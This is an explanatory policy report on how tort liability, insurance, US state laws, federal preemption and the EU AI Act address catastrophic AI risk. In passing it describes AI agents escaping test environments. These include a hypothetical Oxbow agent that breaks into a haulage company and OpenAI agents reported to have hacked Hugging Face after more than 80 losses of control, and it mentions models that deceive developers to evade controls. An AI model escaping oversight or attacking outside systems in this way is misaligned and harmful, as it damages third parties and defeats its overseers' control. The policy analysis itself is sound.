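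Even a company that could pay might misjudge the risk. If its managers think the $100 billion disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, they will expect $1 million of harm a year and refuse to spend $50 million preventing it. Trout thinks overconfidence and the race for market share are bigger problems at the large developers than an inability to pay.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

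In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of disasters that nobody could pay for, before those disasters happen. Developers would pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that they can pay for.

In the hypothetical case of Oxbow AI and Harrow Freight, an agent escaped from a test and cost Harrow $40 million. Suppose each such test has a 1 in 10 chance of an accident like this one and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, of which Oxbow could pay only $20 billion. The unpaid $80 billion amounts to $8 million of expected harm per test. Since only one test in ten leads to a lawsuit, a court would have to award Harrow $80 million on top of its $40 million loss to make Oxbow bear the full risk.

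Juries have no record of past disasters from which to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true figure were one in a million, the right addition would be $800,000. Expert witnesses for the two sides could easily disagree by more than this factor of 100.

Current law also limits punitive damages. They normally require something worse than carelessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An $80 million punitive award would be well within that limit if the victim had lost $40 million, but not if the victim had lost $1 million.

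Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A monitor that stops agents from breaking into haulage companies would not stop a model from helping terrorists make a virus. Weil acknowledged this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replied that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the accident is connected to the larger danger, so that developers gain most by fixing what the two have in common. This is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another number.

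### Compulsory insurance

Suppose the law made the developer insure itself against the full $100 billion. A fair premium would be $100 million a year without the extra security and $10 million with it, so the developer would save $90 million by spending $50 million. But in Shavell's model, this depends on whether the insurer can check the security. An insurer that can't check has to charge the same premium either way, so the developer wouldn't spend the $50 million, a problem economists call moral hazard. It would then be less careful than an uninsured company that stood to lose its own assets.

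Some evidence suggests that American drivers take less care when they are insured, a problem known as moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared states over nearly three decades and found that traffic deaths rose when compulsory-insurance laws led more drivers to buy cover. An insurer of AI developers might limit moral hazard better, because it could inspect a few large clients far more closely than a car insurer can watch a driver.

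A bigger difficulty is that nobody sells a $100 billion policy. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage across all its policies. If the law required that much, the security would lower the fair premium from $20 million to $2 million. That saves $18 million, the same as for the uninsured developer with $20 billion of its own, so the developer still doesn't buy the security. A requirement of this size would do more to make small developers careful if they otherwise have little to lose.

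Trout nonetheless supports an insurance requirement, mainly because insurers could inspect developers, pay for safety research and correct developers' optimism. He would limit it to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, encourage a single specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers, and bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in this market, although he says it did not fund the article. Weil's version would scale the required cover with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

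Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. But a $100 billion minimum would shut out small developers that could easily afford the expected harm of $10 million a year. Shavell makes the same objection with the example of a chemical plant.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Developers can't currently buy anywhere near $20 billion of cover for AI risks. In the filing for its share sale in October 2026, Anthropic warns that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to insure a catastrophic AI incident. Munich Re offers a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

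Many insurers are preparing to remove AI from their ordinary policies. In January a unit of the data company Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, published three optional clauses on generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Some insurers have written their own exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to any claim arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

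By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion later, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had requested, aicentral reported in *The coverage gap*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to choose another insurer if one imposes AI exclusions.

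Insurers are also introducing new policies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027 Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, and that the policy may pay when an agent exceeds its authority. Some cyber insurers now state that they cover AI, but often for small amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

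Insurers worry most about many customers losing money at once, because ordinary insurance relies on most customers not making claims at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in one widely used model.

A developer without insurance pays for its own accidents, so insurance exclusions don't weaken its incentive to be careful unless the damages would exceed its assets. But it also loses an outside check, since underwriters often test an AI system before they cover it. David Sacks, who is on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability after staff had reported a safety issue internally. That might make executives more careful than a fine on the company would.

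Harrow's cyber insurance would probably cover part of its loss. Such policies typically cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). The insurer could then sue Oxbow to recover what it had paid out, and it would have more money and experience for a lawsuit than Harrow, a haulage company.

### A shared pool, as for nuclear power

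The American nuclear industry avoids part of the capacity problem by sharing the cost of accidents. Under the amended Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute afterwards, up to roughly $160 million a reactor. This makes about $16 billion available, which is also the limit of the operators' liability.

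Victims can expect quicker payment under this system, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster, including decommissioning the plant, would cost more than ten times the American pool.

Trout had earlier proposed something similar for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable, which would reduce litigation and make the risk easier to insure. Although a cap limits what developers owe, Trout argues that victims would be better off with one set well above a developer's assets and combined with compulsory insurance, because bankruptcy already limits what they can collect.

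Pooling is better at compensating victims than at making developers careful. Suppose five developers each promised $10 billion, and the law capped their liability at the combined $50 billion. Victims of the $100 billion disaster would get half their losses, compared with a fifth from the single developer that could pay $20 billion. But the developer responsible would pay only $10 billion itself. The $50 million security would save it $9 million a year, half as much as before.

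The other members would have a strong reason to inspect it, since they would pay for most of its mistakes. Nuclear operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But those operators mostly weren't competing for the same customers, whereas AI developers would have to show their most valuable secrets to direct rivals. An outside inspector, such as the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, seems more realistic.

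### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has yet measured whether lawsuits make AI developers safer. Researchers have studied the question most closely in medicine, with mixed results.

Active-duty soldiers can't sue for malpractice over treatment in American military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019). They found that immunity from lawsuits reduced the cost of hospital care by about 5% with no measurable harm to patients, so some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits is probably wasted. But in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common after five states capped malpractice damages in the mid-2000s.

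These results are compatible if the threat of a lawsuit leads to both unnecessary tests and fewer mistakes. AI developers might likewise add both real safeguards and pointless warnings. But the comparison is loose because doctors treat many similar cases and have settled professional standards, which AI developers lack.

The best-known evidence that liability can suppress useful products comes from medical implants. Around 1990 Vitek, a small company, went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers'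 own patenting of polymers hardly changed.

DuPont earned very little from implants, so it could easily leave the market. A cloud company or the supplier of Oxbow's proxy might make the same choice. OpenAI and Anthropic would not, because models are their main business. The study is therefore a good argument for protecting minor suppliers, as Congress did for suppliers of implant materials in 1998, but a weaker argument against liability for frontier developers.

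In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo matched lawsuits against leading medical device firms with the products those firms introduced. After a lawsuit, the defendant and other firms selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products, but there was no such decline in other kinds of device and no slowdown in patenting. The decline wasn't necessarily bad, since some of the missing devices may have been dangerous. Their earlier *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) suggests that liability can also encourage innovation. After laws limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, patenting of medical devices fell, perhaps because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less use for safer equipment. Businesses that could be sued over their AI agents might similarly pay more for safer ones.

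Vaccines show how liability can go wrong. In the 1980s American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine over brain injuries that later research mostly failed to link to it. Several makers left the market, and the price of a dose rose from less than $1 to more than $10. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against the makers and created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without proof of fault.

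Vaccine makers earned little from each dose while the public got most of the benefit, so even modest liability could make production unprofitable. Frontier developers generally charge more for what they provide, although a free model that medical researchers use is more like a vaccine. As with vaccines, the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide involve disputes about causation, and juries may blame the product too readily.

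### Lost products and irreversible harm

The main economic objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit, so it might withhold a model that would do more good than harm. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for liability from the opposite concern, that developers currently impose risks on other people without paying for them. Both concerns are valid, and ideally the government would subsidise the wider benefits and still charge developers for the harm. No liability bill before Congress does this, so which concern matters more depends on how much of a model's value its developer can turn into revenue.

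Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Another objection is that compensation comes too late if a disaster kills millions of people. Supporters of liability can answer that the threat of paying deters developers before an accident happens. This is a good answer for a $5 billion accident. For a disaster that would destroy the company or the courts, the threat works only if developers also expect to pay heavily for near misses, which American law doesn't yet make them do.

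A lawsuit can also take years to reach a verdict, while developers release new models every few months. A developer deciding what to spend on safety today therefore has to guess how juries will eventually judge that spending.

Safety rules avoid some of these problems, because a regulator can order even a company with little money to take a precaution. But Shavell notes that the regulator has to know which precautions are worth ordering, and that a company which follows the rules pays nothing for the harm it still causes. He suspects that a combination of policies would work best. In the example, a regulator could order the $50 million security and leave the remaining $10 million of expected harm a year to liability. The developer with $20 billion would bear $2 million of that, and its potential victims the other $8 million.

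## What have US states enacted, and could Congress override them?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers. These laws mostly require large companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and they leave out the toughest parts of an earlier California bill. Congress has not yet overridden them, but it almost certainly could, because the Constitution lets it regulate products that companies sell across state lines and makes valid federal statutes supreme over state law.

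### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or similar damage from a model acting with little human oversight. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

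The state's attorney general would have enforced the safety duties and could have sought damages, but injured people could not have sued under the bill. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

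The California Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Wiener weakened it in August, partly in response to Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care. Anthropic concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

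Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

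Newsom's first objection is a fair criticism of compute thresholds. The second is weaker, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever its developer meant it to be used. Neither objection fully explains the veto, since the law he signed a year later has the same 10^26 threshold and also applies regardless of setting. That law differs more from the vetoed bill in what it requires developers to do.

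### What SB 53 kept

SB 53, also by Wiener, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law does not ban unreasonably risky releases or require a shutdown capability or an outside audit.

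The law leaves the quality of the plan almost entirely to the company. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms. He supports the light approach but sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors. Publication does at least let outsiders see when a plan lacks detail.

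Incident reporting has a less obvious gap. Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that clause would not have required a report. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's clause on loss of control doesn't require an injury.

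### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and replaced much of the text with California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

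| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Mainly developers above the same two thresholds |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care, no unreasonably risky release | Published framework and model reports | Published framework and model reports |
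| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can injured people sue under it? | No | No | No |

New York also gives its Department of Financial Services some power to write rules, which could make the published plans more informative. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

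Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its transparency duties are substantially the same as California's, but it also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Virginia's law on independent verification organisations only requires state officials to study the idea, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

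SB 315 barely defines what makes an audit good enough. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for catastrophic risk. The act gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. The developer also pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests he is right to worry. Even so, an audit would give Illinois an outside check on whether a company follows its own plan, which California lacks.

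### California sues OpenAI under older laws

No state appears to have announced a fine under any of the three laws. So far, only the main duties in California's SB 53 could have led to one, because New York's law isn't yet in force and Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. The most important state case over the Hugging Face breach is based on older law.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after subpoenaing the company in the autumn. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that the company missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

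One of the two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it kept its tests under strict control. The "unlawful" part can also cover breaches of other laws, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support such a claim.

The other claim is public nuisance, conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California courts have used it to make former lead paint manufacturers pay for cleaning up homes, so the claim isn't far-fetched. But lead paint was a lasting danger in thousands of houses, whereas Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public generally, not just the companies its agents attacked.

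California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately, but the court order Bonta wants is probably the greater threat to OpenAI. It would force the company to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

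OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and its spokesman pointed to stronger safeguards and published reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

### A moratorium with nothing in its place

The first serious attempt at preemption would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, without creating federal safety duties to replace them. House Republicans put the measure in the 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

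That margin overstates the opposition. Sen. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after his compromise with Sen. Marsha Blackburn on a five-year version collapsed. Many Republicans still wanted some form of preemption. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that in November President Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, called for including a ban on state AI rules in the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a third plan, to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety.

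### What the executive order achieved

Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Under the order, states with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous" would also become ineligible for any funds from the $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that were not needed for building networks.

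An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that a law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. It could argue that the law places too great a burden on trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling certain pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though most of the farms affected were in other states.

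On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly displaces state laws like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. A policy statement wouldn't bind a judge. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that opposes preemption, answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

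Pressure has probably done more than legal argument to weaken state laws. The Justice Department and xAI challenged Colorado's law in court, and in May the state replaced it with a milder one before any judge ruled. But the original law was already controversial in Colorado, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change many people there wanted.

The administration's influence is clearer in Utah. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state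 senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have created federal duties on transparency and outside verification. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The main federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

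The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how many state laws the draft would displace. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes the draft as turning the three states' frontier laws into national standards. It also lists two other California laws that the draft would wholly or partly displace, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and the other requiring large companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have preserved product liability claims and laws on how people use AI after its release.

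Bullock thinks the effect would have been much wider, because the draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe to release. For example, a state law that forbids companies to offer a chatbot that encourages self-harm regulates, on its face, a product after release. But if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development.

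The closest precedent Bullock cites is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for running slaughterhouses. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. The analogy isn't exact, since the federal meat law used broader language than the draft, but Bullock has a good case that states couldn't avoid the draft's limits by calling a rule for developers a rule about deployment.

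Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Critics included Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO, as Hendrix records. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to attack state laws.

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He would accept Congress overriding only state laws on catastrophic risk, and only if it replaced them with federal rules at least as strong.

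### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, comes close to that trade. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

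California's suit against OpenAI could therefore probably continue, because unfair competition and public nuisance laws apply to every kind of business. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive because whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas. That protection matters because the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes.

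The effect on the three frontier laws is less clear because section 9 doesn't define "new". SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all survive if the word means "adopted after this act", but their main provisions would fall if it means "additional to the federal duties". The second reading fits better with the ban on states "enforcing" such laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors also intended this reading, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three statutes as targets. But a judge would give a sponsor's summary little weight if the text contradicted it. Congress could avoid years of litigation by listing the laws it wants to displace.

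Section 9 is narrower than the June clause but would last longer, because it has no expiry date. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia objected to three years of preemption, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to Section 9, which would continue until Congress repealed it.

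The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules, and nobody has to hire a verification organisation until the department has licensed one. Section 9 does not delay preemption until then, so if the department missed its deadlines, states would lose their laws before the federal system was fully working.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could choose to receive the reports on large developers and could sue for the same fines as the federal government, but the state's case would have to wait if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations. A federal administration with little interest in the law therefore couldn't make it meaningless just by doing nothing, although it would still write the rules and license the verifiers.

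### One Illinois audit under a floor and a ceiling

The federal minimum wage is an example of a floor. It is $7.25 an hour, but Illinois requires $15 for most workers. If the federal figure were a ceiling, Illinois could not require more than $7.25.

Suppose a developer covered by Illinois's audit duty has spent $800 million on AI over the past three years, less than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for audits. If federal law set a ceiling on state rules, the Illinois duty would disappear and no law would require an audit of this company. If federal law set a floor for state rules, the company would still have to hire an auditor in 2028.

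The difference is smaller for a company as large as OpenAI, because federal law would require a yearly audit and continuing verification under either rule. If federal law set only a floor, the company might need a second audit for Illinois, though one auditor could probably do most of the work for both.

Trahan plans to revise section 9 so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal act, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November.

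It may be hard to decide which laws are more protective. Illinois's audit requirement would cover the company in the example, but the federal one wouldn't. However, SB 315 does not require auditors to be licensed, while the FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess the biggest developers. If a court compared the two systems as a whole, it might find Illinois's weaker and strike it down, leaving the $800 million developer with no audit. If it compared them duty by duty for each company, the Illinois requirement would stand. The final text should specify the second method, because otherwise the floor could remove protections it is meant to preserve.

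### One national rule or fifty state ones

The strongest argument for a single national rule is that developers train a frontier model once and sell it in every state. If Illinois and New York required different tests before release, a company would have to satisfy both states or withdraw from one. The strictest large state could in effect set policy for the whole country, although voters elsewhere would have no say.

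Bullock adds that only the federal government has the money and expertise to supervise this industry properly. He wants it to start building that capacity now, because it couldn't build it in just a few months if AI became much more dangerous. This is a good reason for a federal law, but not necessarily for preemption, since the Commerce Department could hire experts while the state laws stayed in force.

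Industry groups emphasize cost more. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue if businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The figure is also a poor estimate of the effect of section 9, which would displace only a handful of laws that apply to a few very large companies.

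Matt Schruers, who runs the association, gave a better example at the December debate. Some state laws require online services to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information those services would need to do so. That is a real conflict, but section 9 wouldn't resolve it, because the bill leaves laws protecting children to the states.

The patchwork of state laws is much less of a problem for frontier developers so far. California's, New York's and Illinois's transparency duties are nearly identical, so one framework can largely satisfy all three. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system if it is about as strict as the state's own. The patchwork argument will become stronger if more states pass laws and those laws begin to differ.

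Supporters of state action argue that states can try ideas and show Congress which ones work. The June draft lends this some support, since it copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. States have also been faster. Pennsylvania state senator Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican, told NPR that waiting for Congress "just takes too long" (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

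But state experiments are useful only if someone measures the results. Illinois could show whether yearly audits find problems that companies missed, though a federal ceiling in 2027 would end that test before the first audit. It would be harder to learn much from comparing California and New York, because their laws are so similar and the catastrophes they aim to prevent are rare.

The two sides' positions on frontier AI are closer than their slogans. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, roughly the division in section 9. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which courts could settle any direct conflicts. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

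## What have legislatures outside the United States done?

The European Union has gone further than Congress or any American state. Its AI Act sets safety requirements for risky uses of AI and for the largest general-purpose models, and a revised product liability law treats software as a product. But the EU has delayed much of the AI Act because the technical standards weren't ready, and it dropped a second proposed liability law written specifically for AI. South Korea has safety requirements but no AI liability law, and Britain so far has neither.

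### Who checks a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as using AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities. It also sets separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI and for general-purpose models.

High-risk uses include hiring, education, policing, border control and regulated products such as medical devices. The company that develops such a system (the "provider" in the act) must manage the system's risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers in Europe.

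For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), a copy of the official text, sets out the procedure. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its quality management system and compares its technical documents with the act's requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match those documents. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns this procedure to seven of the eight areas on the act's main list of high-risk uses. Those seven don't require a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

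The eighth area is biometrics, such as facial recognition. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, providers that have applied official technical standards may either assess their own biometric systems or have a notified body do it. Other providers must use a notified body.

| System | Who checks it before sale | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, policing and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
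| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has applied official standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under existing law, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |
| The largest general-purpose models | The provider | 2 August 2025; the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 |

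A CE mark on hiring software will show only that the provider considers it compliant, not that an authorised body has certified it. Regulators can still inspect the software later and fine the provider.

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. The first three rows of the table show the new dates. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the amendments in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

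The EU set the procedure and the deadline before anyone had written the standards, and then had to move the deadline. Congress could run into the same problem. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against it, since no developer has to hire a verifier until the government has licensed one.

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

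### Duties for the largest models

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55 of the act, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces. They must test their models, including by deliberately attacking them (red-teaming), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

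The European Commission can raise or lower the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, whereas officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's. It can also designate models below the threshold, which lets it cover small, capable ones. The EU act's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. This makes it more flexible than the American definitions but harder for companies to apply.

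The provider tests the model, and nobody has to approve it before release. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

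So far this resembles a more detailed version of California's SB 53, but the two differ more in enforcement. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Oxbow AI, the invented developer with $6 billion in revenue over three years, could owe about $60 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

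### The first investigations

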